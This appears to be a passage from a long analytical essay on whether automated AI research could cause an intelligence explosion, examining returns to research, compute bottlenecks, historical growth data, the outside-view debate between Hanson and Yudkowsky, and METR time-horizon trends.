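AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for the final training runs of its models. The equation therefore needs computing power for experiments as a second input, and the result depends on how far thinking can substitute for it.

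A common way to combine two inputs is to raise each to a power and multiply the results, with the powers adding up to 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for research in general, with thinking as one input and physical labour and equipment as the other. If thinking has a power of 0.7 and the other input stays fixed, the returns to research fall to 0.7 times their previous value, so an *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.84 and growth slows instead of accelerating.

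This form is a special case of a more general relationship, which economists describe by an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements. For example, a restaurant with one stove gains little from a hundred cooks. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table gives thinking and computing power equal weight and holds computing power fixed.

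| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times as much thinking | Research effort with a million times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the results match Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking, so research effort never doubles, no matter how many AI researchers there are. With an elasticity of 2, the same researchers have a very large effect. The elasticity can therefore matter more than any plausible difference in *r*.

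*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing power and scientists, then tested whether its results held at other values. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for leading AI companies from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of about 0.

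These results point in opposite directions and rest on limited data about wages and research computing, so Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call them inconclusive. But the two models show that the most important fact about AI research is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Suppose a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the computing power of the largest training run, and a company can afford the equivalent of ten of those training runs a year for experiments. It can do 1,000 experiments a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. If researchers can learn the same things from experiments that use a thousandth of the computing power, it can do a million. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger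 scales.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest a way around the computing bottleneck. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so as software improves, the same computers could run more of them or run them faster. If the number of experiments grew in proportion to *A*, computing power would no longer hold research back, and the condition for acceleration would again be *r* > 1.

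This works only if an experiment of a given kind stays equally useful. If a useful experiment always has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues explain that better algorithms make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. The company in the example would run better experiments, but still only 1,000 a year.

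### When people still do some of the work

The equation with *L* proportional to *A* assumes that AI does all AI research. Tadepalli models gradual automation in which people always do some of the tasks. This model divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

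AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for growth to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks more and more efficiently, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers is spread over more and more tasks. In the long run, whichever of the two has weaker returns determines whether progress accelerates.

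How much the human tasks limit research output depends on another elasticity of substitution, the one between tasks. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them. If the elasticity is 0, meaning that research needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. If it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, output can rise about 370-fold, because a huge amount of work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work. Tadepalli takes the 0.61 from another growth model, not from observations of AI research.

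Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of time horizons to estimate how fast capability improves. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. If the remaining research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's longer test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. After removing the effect of larger training runs, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

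The estimate for efficiency is only just above the threshold, and both estimates are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. As Tadepalli notes, this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI researchers with better judgement than any person, which could make one more likely.

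Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly concludes that how much AI speeds up any field of research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

An older and broader model, from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, also includes hardware research and rising investment in computers. Davidson measures the length of a takeoff mainly as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. Including hardware adds another, slower feedback loop, because chip factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost at once.

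Davidson also distinguishes the growth of AI's abilities from its effect on the economy. In the model, unlimited thinking would raise world output only about fourfold if machines and technology stayed fixed, because building things like houses would still take materials and equipment. A hard takeoff in capabilities could therefore be well under way before economic statistics showed it.

Christiano's test measures how suddenly the doubling time of world output falls. Davidson's best guess was that the doubling time would fall by a factor of 3 or 4 once or twice during the transition, for instance from 24 years to 8 and then to 2. Davidson also gave more than a 20 percent chance of a fall by more than a factor of 8 in one step, and thought it plausible that no step would exceed a factor of 2. The model has many more parts, but its forecast is not much narrower.

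### Published estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Tadepalli, for instance, estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

Others have used different kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls their work the most detailed to date but says the evidence for explosive growth is not conclusive. Davidson and Houlden drew on the same work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for several areas of AI in 2025, measuring research input by the number of people publishing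 papers in each area.

| Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | None given | Language models, with computing power counted as an input |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
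| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Several kinds of software |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The seven estimates are not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on several of them and they share methods and data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent measurements would be.

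These estimates of *r* may all be too high, because computing power grew very quickly over the same years and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. Tadepalli compares four estimates of annual growth in efficiency. Dividing each by the same growth in staff would put *r* anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which made up a 2.6-fold gain out of a total of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The other improvements came while computing power was growing, and a takeoff driven by software alone would not have that growth.

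Other errors could go the other way. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out better tools for models and improvements made after initial training. Most also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of efficiency have similar returns.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model has to help with research for progress to keep accelerating on its own, which lets them avoid assuming full automation. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. With *r* at about 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI while its models improved by 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, and the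 engineers probably overestimated the gain.

On these figures, AI research had not reached the threshold by the summer of 2026. But the benefit from each extra point seems to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the latest value. The calculation is better evidence about that period than about what would happen once AI could do nearly all the work.

### What the equations assume

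The equation produces infinities because it assumes that improvements feed back continuously. Ord argues that real improvements arrive in steps, since somebody has to train or modify a system before it can help build the next one. He calls this delay the generation time. If this delay can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, so efficiency can't become infinite in that period, however much each step adds.

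A minimum generation time could limit progress long before its pace approached infinity. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks. If each new model took 90 days to train, it would have to be nearly a hundred times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Companies could update models between training runs or shorten the runs, but Ord expects both methods to reach a limit.

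This is only partly reassuring, because a hard takeoff doesn't need infinite growth. If a system improved by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times better after a year. Ord uses the start of this sequence as an example of growth that accelerates but never becomes infinite.

The equation also assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same, but Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and then progress slows until the rest improves. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. And *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. If there is room for only ten more doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, growth in the example with *r* at 1.2 is just twice as fast at the end as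 at the beginning.

Some conclusions don't depend on the parameter values. Automating research doesn't guarantee acceleration, and if thinking and computing power are complements, extra thinking eventually stops helping unless computing power grows too. The threshold is at *r* = 1 for any values of *a* and *b*, provided that the number of effective researchers is proportional to software efficiency and nothing else holds them back. But whether AI research is above the threshold, and how fast a takeoff would be, depend on numbers that may not be possible to estimate from historical data.

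The elasticity between thinking and computing power has the largest effect. In the example with *r* at 1.2 and 640 times as many researchers, five doublings take 12 days if experiments never delay research. They take about three years if thinking and computing power have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, and better software doesn't reduce the computing power that experiments need.

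## Economic and hardware growth data

Kurzweil's chart projected Moore's law at the same slope even after machines had far overtaken people. When Yudkowsky questioned this in 2001, Kurzweil answered that the law would continue because superhuman machines would develop the technology it needed. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got more capable, so each doubling would still take the same time. He was answering on the spot, and apparently changed his position later. But many forecasts depend on something like his answer, because they treat the trend as established and give little weight to who does the research.

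Yudkowsky read the chart differently. It shows only how long each doubling takes, which is the amount of work required divided by the speed of the engineers doing it. If the engineers became a thousand times faster, the trend would stay the same only if the work also grew a thousandfold at about the same time, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

The trend may also be smooth partly because of planning. Yudkowsky suggests that the chipmaker Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected. If so, the straight line partly reflects business decisions, and the work required for each doubling could have varied a good deal without changing the line.

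A defender of the chart can reply that engineers have counted transistors for decades, but nobody has measured "difficulty" or observed a superhuman engineer. Economists had a similar argument about method in the 1970s.

### The Lucas critique

For years, unemployment in the United States had tended to be low when inflation was high, and vice versa. Economists call this relation the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

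But the data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped trying, to push unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and the country got high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a regularity in past data may depend on the policy in force at the time, so it can fail when the policy changes. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

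AI would change who does the research. Human brains may have evolved a little in the last ten thousand years, but, as Yudkowsky notes, their basic design has not changed. The growth curves therefore measure how fast humans solved a series of problems, not how fast AI would have solved them.

Lucas proposed modeling the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and checking that the model reproduces the old curve before using it to predict a new one. This method still relies on the old data, so citing the Lucas critique as a reason to dismiss growth data leaves out his remedy.

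### Two worlds with the same history

An invented example shows how far the critique applies. Suppose there are two worlds, Desk and Bench. In both, chip density has doubled every two years for half a century. Research budgets, which pay for equipment as well as salaries, have grown at the same rate in both worlds, just enough to offset the rising difficulty of the work.

The worlds differ only in how researchers split their time between thinking and waiting for experiments and machinery. Thinking takes up 99 percent of the time needed for each doubling in Desk and 50 percent in Bench. AI then takes over the thinking in both worlds, while budgets keep growing by the same proportion with each doubling. The table shows how long a doubling then takes, calculated with Amdahl's law and ignoring physical limits.

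| Speed of thought, compared with a person's | Months per doubling in Desk | Months per doubling in Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all of past history) | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 12.0 |

If the AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, ten doublings take about 80 days in Desk and ten years in Bench. A legislature would have time to hold hearings, pass a law and amend it in Bench, but would barely have time to schedule hearings in Desk.

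Another century of data would not have helped anyone predict which of these would happen, because it would only have added observations to the top row, where the two worlds are identical. We could build a similar pair of worlds that differ in how much a better-designed mind helps, since nobody has edited researchers' brains either.

Growth curves can't distinguish Desk from Bench, but people in either world could find out which one they lived in by asking engineers to keep diaries, or by counting how many hours a week the laboratories stood empty. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that the speed of a takeoff is unknowable.

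### Hanson's case for the outside view

Hanson thinks forecasters should rely on the historical record more than on theories about causes, partly because of findings in psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip to the shops. The more details they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate their predictions become. Planners who know a project closely also tend to predict when it will be finished less accurately than experienced outsiders do. Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case the inside view.

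Most writing about AI takeoff takes the inside view. In 2008 posts that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Hanson warned that people usually justify the inside view by explaining why the current case is an exception, as investors in the dotcom boom did when they said the old rules no longer applied. He also thought it "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and that ones like "difficulty" and "optimization power" should explain something about ordinary research before anyone relied on them to predict what superhuman machines will do.

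Past cases of self-reinforcing improvement also give reason for caution. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson observed that sets of tools often help improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth described the data well.

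| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because, in the model, the industrial revolution is a slow transition that was still under way when Hanson wrote. World output was then doubling about every 15 years, and the 6.3-year doubling time is the pace it would approach once the transition was complete.

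The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new growth mode brought a similar acceleration, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

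The best-known advocate of the outside view found that the historical record is consistent with an enormous jump in the growth rate. A sceptic who appeals to the outside view therefore can't look only at the last century of steady growth. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has studied the possibility of explosive growth, similarly argues that growth has sped up a great deal over the whole of history, and that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to rule out another increase in the rate.

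Hanson's record also complicates the argument from constant brains. Farmers and factory owners had much the same brains as hunters, yet the growth rate of output rose more than a hundredfold with farming and again with industry. Unchanging brains therefore can't fully explain the pace of past growth.

### How much the growth modes can support

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the twentieth century with actual growth. World output grew 37-fold. His preferred model, the one in the table, predicted 22-fold growth, while a simpler model, a plain sum of four exponential curves, predicted 35-fold. But the simpler model gives a much wider range of doubling times for the next mode, from about 18 days to four years.

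The timing is even less certain. Hanson estimated when the next mode would arrive by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes. This gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode he used. The first two dates had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. In another version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

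The series also has only 54 points, just two of them before 10,000 BC, so the growth rate of the hunting economy rests on very little data. Both of those points began as population estimates, because nobody could measure output directly. The economist Brad De Long's method for converting population into output assumes a simple relation between population growth and income per person.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a researcher who has modelled the same history argued that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits if the modeller treats every gap between curve and data as random error without saying how such errors arise. The researcher also thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than verbal debate.

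Three transitions would be a small sample even with perfect data. The data seem to support the possibility of a large acceleration, but not much confidence in a doubling time of two weeks.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Yudkowsky objected that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different set of past cases, or reference class. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman AI with earlier progress in chips, and Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming. Someone in an online discussion grouped it with predictions of the coming of a new world, none of which have come true so far. The first comparison implies steady progress, the second implies a sudden acceleration, and the third implies that nothing will happen. We can't use the outside view to choose among them.

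The same thing happened in a later debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Christiano favoured comparisons with chess programs, ships, computers and world output, all of which improved fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky favoured comparisons with nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and the step from chimpanzees to humans. The essay calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis" and gives the example of someone arguing that AI will be slow because a computer's metal case makes it resemble a turtle.

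Yudkowsky also argued that the outside view would probably do badly here. Last year's date is a good guide to when people will finish their Christmas shopping because the task changes very little from year to year. But a machine that does its own research differs from every past invention more than past inventions differ from each other. He took the disagreement over reference classes as a sign that forecasters were extrapolating too far from past cases.

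Yudkowsky also thought it was a mistake to pick one favourite curve from history and assume that AI will follow it. After the invention of printing, the number of books written in Europe grew faster than exponentially for a time, but exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program only steady gains in its rating. A good theory should explain both facts. He therefore wanted a model of the causes behind the curves, much as Lucas had.

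But people can choose causal models as freely as reference classes. Desk and Bench are both causal models that fit all of history, and someone who already expects a hard takeoff will probably find Desk more natural. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. He replied that people who disagree about causes can look for evidence on each proposed cause separately, whereas people with different reference classes have no way to take the argument further.

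That is an advantage only once somebody collects the evidence. Hanson's approach also has an advantage, because he could test his curves on data up to 1900 and see where they went wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that his 2013 model made only qualitative predictions, so nobody could have tested it in the same way. The growth modes are some evidence about how large a change in the world economy could be, but we need to know what research consists of to find out whether faster thinking would cause such a change.

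### Falling research productivity

The number of researchers has changed enormously, while the speed of their brains has not, so historical data can provide some evidence about the returns to adding more researchers. By the mid-2010s, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Moore's law continued at the same pace only because companies kept expanding their research.

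The 2017 working paper version, which has fuller figures, defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity also fell in medicine, in most of the crops the paper examined, and in more than 85 percent of the firms it examined.

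Thorstad uses evidence of this kind against Chalmers, but falling research productivity doesn't by itself stop research from speeding itself up. In the simplest growth models, that depends on whether the returns to research, *r*, are above 1, and we can calculate *r* from these figures.

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, or roughly three-million-fold, while research effort doubled about four times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so *r* was about 5. Other measures of industry-wide research spending give values between about 4.6 and 7.2, while Intel's spending alone, which grew much faster, gives about 2.5. For the whole economy, the working paper's figures imply an *r* of only about 0.3.

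| Field | Average yearly fall in research productivity | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8 percent | About 5 |
| US economy | 5.3 percent | About 0.3 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but the returns to research were far higher. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the rapid expansion of chip research. Better chips were so valuable that companies kept adding researchers even as each one contributed less to the growth rate.

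The comparison helps assess Yudkowsky's argument that a rise in difficulty steep enough to stop AI researchers would also have stopped human engineers from improving computers exponentially. The argument does not hold in general, because a growing number of researchers can keep growth exponential even when *r* is well below 1, as in the US economy. For chips, however, the data support his conclusion. Difficulty rose slowly enough that progress would have sped up if the number of researchers had doubled with each doubling of chip density, provided nothing else held them back.

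Chip factories would hold them back, and AI companies now rely heavily on better software, for which most estimates of *r* are much closer to 1. Neither chip design nor the whole economy closely resembles AI research. Forecasters can cite measurements for either comparison, but the two should lead them to expect very different futures.

These figures also don't determine how much copying an AI would immediately speed up research. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents in the research equation. If a company suddenly had ten times as many researchers, progress would immediately become ten times faster with no penalty for working in parallel, but only 2.5 times faster with a penalty exponent of 0.4. Both cases are consistent with an *r* of 5. Bloom and colleagues assume no penalty in their main calculation, but note that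 duplicated work may do more harm when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Copying an AI would increase the number of researchers far more abruptly than that, so gradual hiring in the past may be too optimistic a guide.

### What is getting harder

Some economists dispute the interpretation of these results. Chips in the mid-2010s were millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it unsurprising that the next doubling took many times more researchers. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as much density as before. Ideas seem to get harder to find only if we expect the same number of people to produce the same percentage growth forever. Bloom and colleagues concede most of this, and say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The wording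 doesn't affect *r*, which counts doublings on both sides.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question whether productivity growth was ever exponential. They find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If they are right, a falling percentage growth rate needs no special explanation. Economists can therefore disagree about the shape of past growth as well as how to extrapolate it.

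Ideas might also be as easy to find as ever but harder to turn into growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms get more patents from each unit of research than they used to, but grow less for a given increase in patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are a doubtful measure, since firms may be patenting smaller ideas. The distinction between finding ideas and selling them matters for takeoff because a company that finds a better training method can use it at once to improve its own AI, without selling it to anyone. If the difficulty is mainly in selling, the decline in growth from research in the wider economy is weaker evidence of what would happen inside an AI company.

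Yudkowsky gives other reasons why progress has stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists has risen. Each has different consequences for AI.

| Why more scientists have not brought faster progress | Would many copies of an AI help? | Would a faster AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Problems get harder as scientists solve the easy ones | Partly | Partly |
| Each discovery has to wait for the one before | Very little | Yes |
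| Human institutions waste much of the extra effort | Yes, if AIs organise themselves better | Yes |

He leans towards the explanation in the last row. Scientists compete for funding and status, and may reject a new theory until the older generation retires. He also suggests that organisations may have room for only a few people to do important work, though he admits that the mechanism isn't very plausible and the sociology of science isn't his field. We can't use the growth record to work out how much each explanation contributes, because all three produce the same curve.

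### Recent slowdowns

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that many growth rates have been falling. World output grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Output has doubled about three times since 1960, and in the earlier record three doublings had always brought faster growth. In hardware, the fastest supercomputer of the early 2020s was about a tenth as fast as it would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued.

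Meanwhile, computers were taking over more mental work. They have been far better than people at arithmetic and storing information for decades, and scientists rely on them heavily. The sceptics argue that if human thinking were the main thing holding back progress, growth should have accelerated as machines took over some of that thinking. They conclude that progress depends on many things, including energy, materials and manufacturing, and that replacing human thought would remove only one bottleneck.

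Falling growth rates alone are weak evidence against a hard takeoff, as the more careful sceptics accept. The Lucas critique applies to slowdowns as much as to accelerations. In standard growth models, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, and families in most countries now have fewer children than they did in 1960. These models predict slower growth while people do the research, but they also predict that growth could speed up if AI took over. The choice of measure also matters. Supercomputers fell behind their trend, but Li estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing rapidly.

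The argument from computers' past successes is better, because computers did speed up part of researchers' work. If calculation took up a tenth of researchers' time, even an infinitely fast calculator would have made research only 11 percent faster. So we shouldn't expect an explosion merely because AI becomes superhuman at one more task. But we can't infer from this what would happen if machines sped up all of the thinking, since none of it would be left to people.

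### Gains that can happen only once

Growth data also don't show which past gains could happen again. The economist Robert Gordon argues that several inventions behind the rapid growth between 1870 and 1970 were unrepeatable. Messages, for example, already travel at close to the speed of light, so engineers can't make them much faster. Many electric motors already turn around 90 percent of the energy they use into motion, so their efficiency can't double again.

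The human ability to accumulate knowledge may have been another one-time gain. If it accounts for most of our success, AI without a comparable gain might improve on people much less than people improved on apes.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold. We have to teach each other slowly, in words, while copies of an AI might transfer whole skills. A critic can reply that the first 1 percent could be worth more than the remaining 99, because going from no shared knowledge to some is a bigger change than going from some to a lot. But the history of printing is evidence against this, since printing seems to have brought very large gains even though people already had speech and writing.

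There could also be a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything that can be understood. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, humans have already crossed it, so no superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky finds this less plausible, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

He concludes that claims about one-time gains are hard to test against growth records, and this seems right. A curve shows that growth sped up after printing, but not whether another invention could do the same. All gains are one-time in a sense, since an invention like the steam engine is only made once, and long-run growth has come from a series of them. We have no strong reason to think the series is about to end, but we can't be sure from the record that it will continue.

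### What survives of the claim about growth data

Growth data have some relevance to difference arguments. The chip data alone rule out the theory that each equal step of improvement always takes exponentially more research, since Moore's law would then have stopped long ago. They also show that rising difficulty doesn't necessarily cancel the gains from adding researchers. These records would count against a difference argument whose fourth premise conflicted with them, and against any objection to the argument that did.

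The weak form, that the data do not settle the main quantities, survives, but it applies to some properties of computers more than others.

| Change in the researchers | How much it has varied in the past | What growth data can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More of them, added gradually | 18-fold in chips since 1971 | The ratio *r* for that field, if the measurements are good |
| Many more at once, as with copying | Very little | A rough guide, probably too optimistic |
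| Faster thinking | Only for narrow tasks such as calculation | Almost nothing about speeding up all thought |
| Better-designed minds | Hardly at all in recorded history | Nothing directly |

The historical record is therefore most useful for assessing the effect of copying minds, which Yudkowsky expected to matter least. It is least useful for assessing faster or better-designed minds, where he expected the largest gains. AI systems already differ in speed, number and design, and researchers can vary all three on purpose, which nobody could do with human brains.

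## Data on AI progress

Curves of world output and transistor counts reflect the work of human researchers, who can't be copied. Curves of AI progress look more relevant, because AI systems have always had the properties the difference argument relies on. Anyone with the weights could copy GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as easily as a model from 2026, and its developers could edit it or run it on faster chips. If these properties make AI improve unusually quickly, they have done so from the start, and the curves of AI progress already include their effect. Forecasters could then extend those curves and ignore the difference argument.

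This is the strongest reply to the claim that trends provide no evidence about takeoff, and it is partly right. Developers have relied on copying and editing models for years, for example when they pool what thousands of copies of a model learn from practice problems. The data on AI progress already include any speedup from these methods.

But the difference argument is about researchers, and people did most of the research behind these curves, choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results at human speed. The Lucas critique therefore applies to AI trends as well, because the curves don't show how fast AI would improve if AI did the research. However, AI is taking over the research while people are still measuring the curves, so any effect of this change should start to appear in them.

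### What each side predicts

If the curves already include everything that matters, the doubling time of AI capabilities should stay roughly constant as long as spending grows as before. If AI systems speed up progress and gradually take over the research, the doubling time should shorten bit by bit. If AI contributes little until it can do almost all of the research, the doubling time should stay constant and then fall abruptly.

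*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model that can help estimate how large a change to expect. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling the computing power counts as the same advance as finding algorithms that need half as much. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

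The table assumes that computing power and algorithms each contribute half of the progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its past rate. It starts from METR's long-run estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 196 days.

| Research labour, compared with hiring people alone | Speed of algorithmic progress | Days per doubling of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 196 |
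| 2 | 1.4 | 162 |
| 4 | 2 | 131 |
| 9 | 3 | 98 |
| 100 | 10 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 |

The first steps of an acceleration are hard to detect. METR's confidence interval for the long-run doubling time is 162 to 223 days, so even if AI doubled the research labour, the new doubling time would still be at the edge of that interval. A move from the top row to the bottom row within a few months would be unmistakable, at least in hindsight.

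Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. AI's contribution could therefore still be increasing even if the doubling time shortens once and then stays constant.

### Time horizons

The best-known series is METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

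METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times over several periods, using the original tasks and a revised set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest doubling time, 3.6 months.

| Period | Tasks | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 |
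| Since 2024 | Original | 109 |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | New, harder | About 110 |

Up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted METR's data better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but a constant doubling time no longer fits, at least for software tasks. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025.

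However, much of the change came too early for automated AI research to have caused it. The 89-day figure covers models released up to late 2025, and Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the automation of AI research had only just begun. AI was already helping people write code in 2025, but that help seems unlikely to have been enough to more than halve the doubling time. On the assumptions of the first table, a reduction that large would have required about a twelvefold increase in research labour.

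Time horizons also don't clearly show doubling times shortening further in 2026, since 110 days is longer than 89. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR changed the tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact, but neither shows a curve that gets steeper every few months.

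The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short. This possible bias remains untested.

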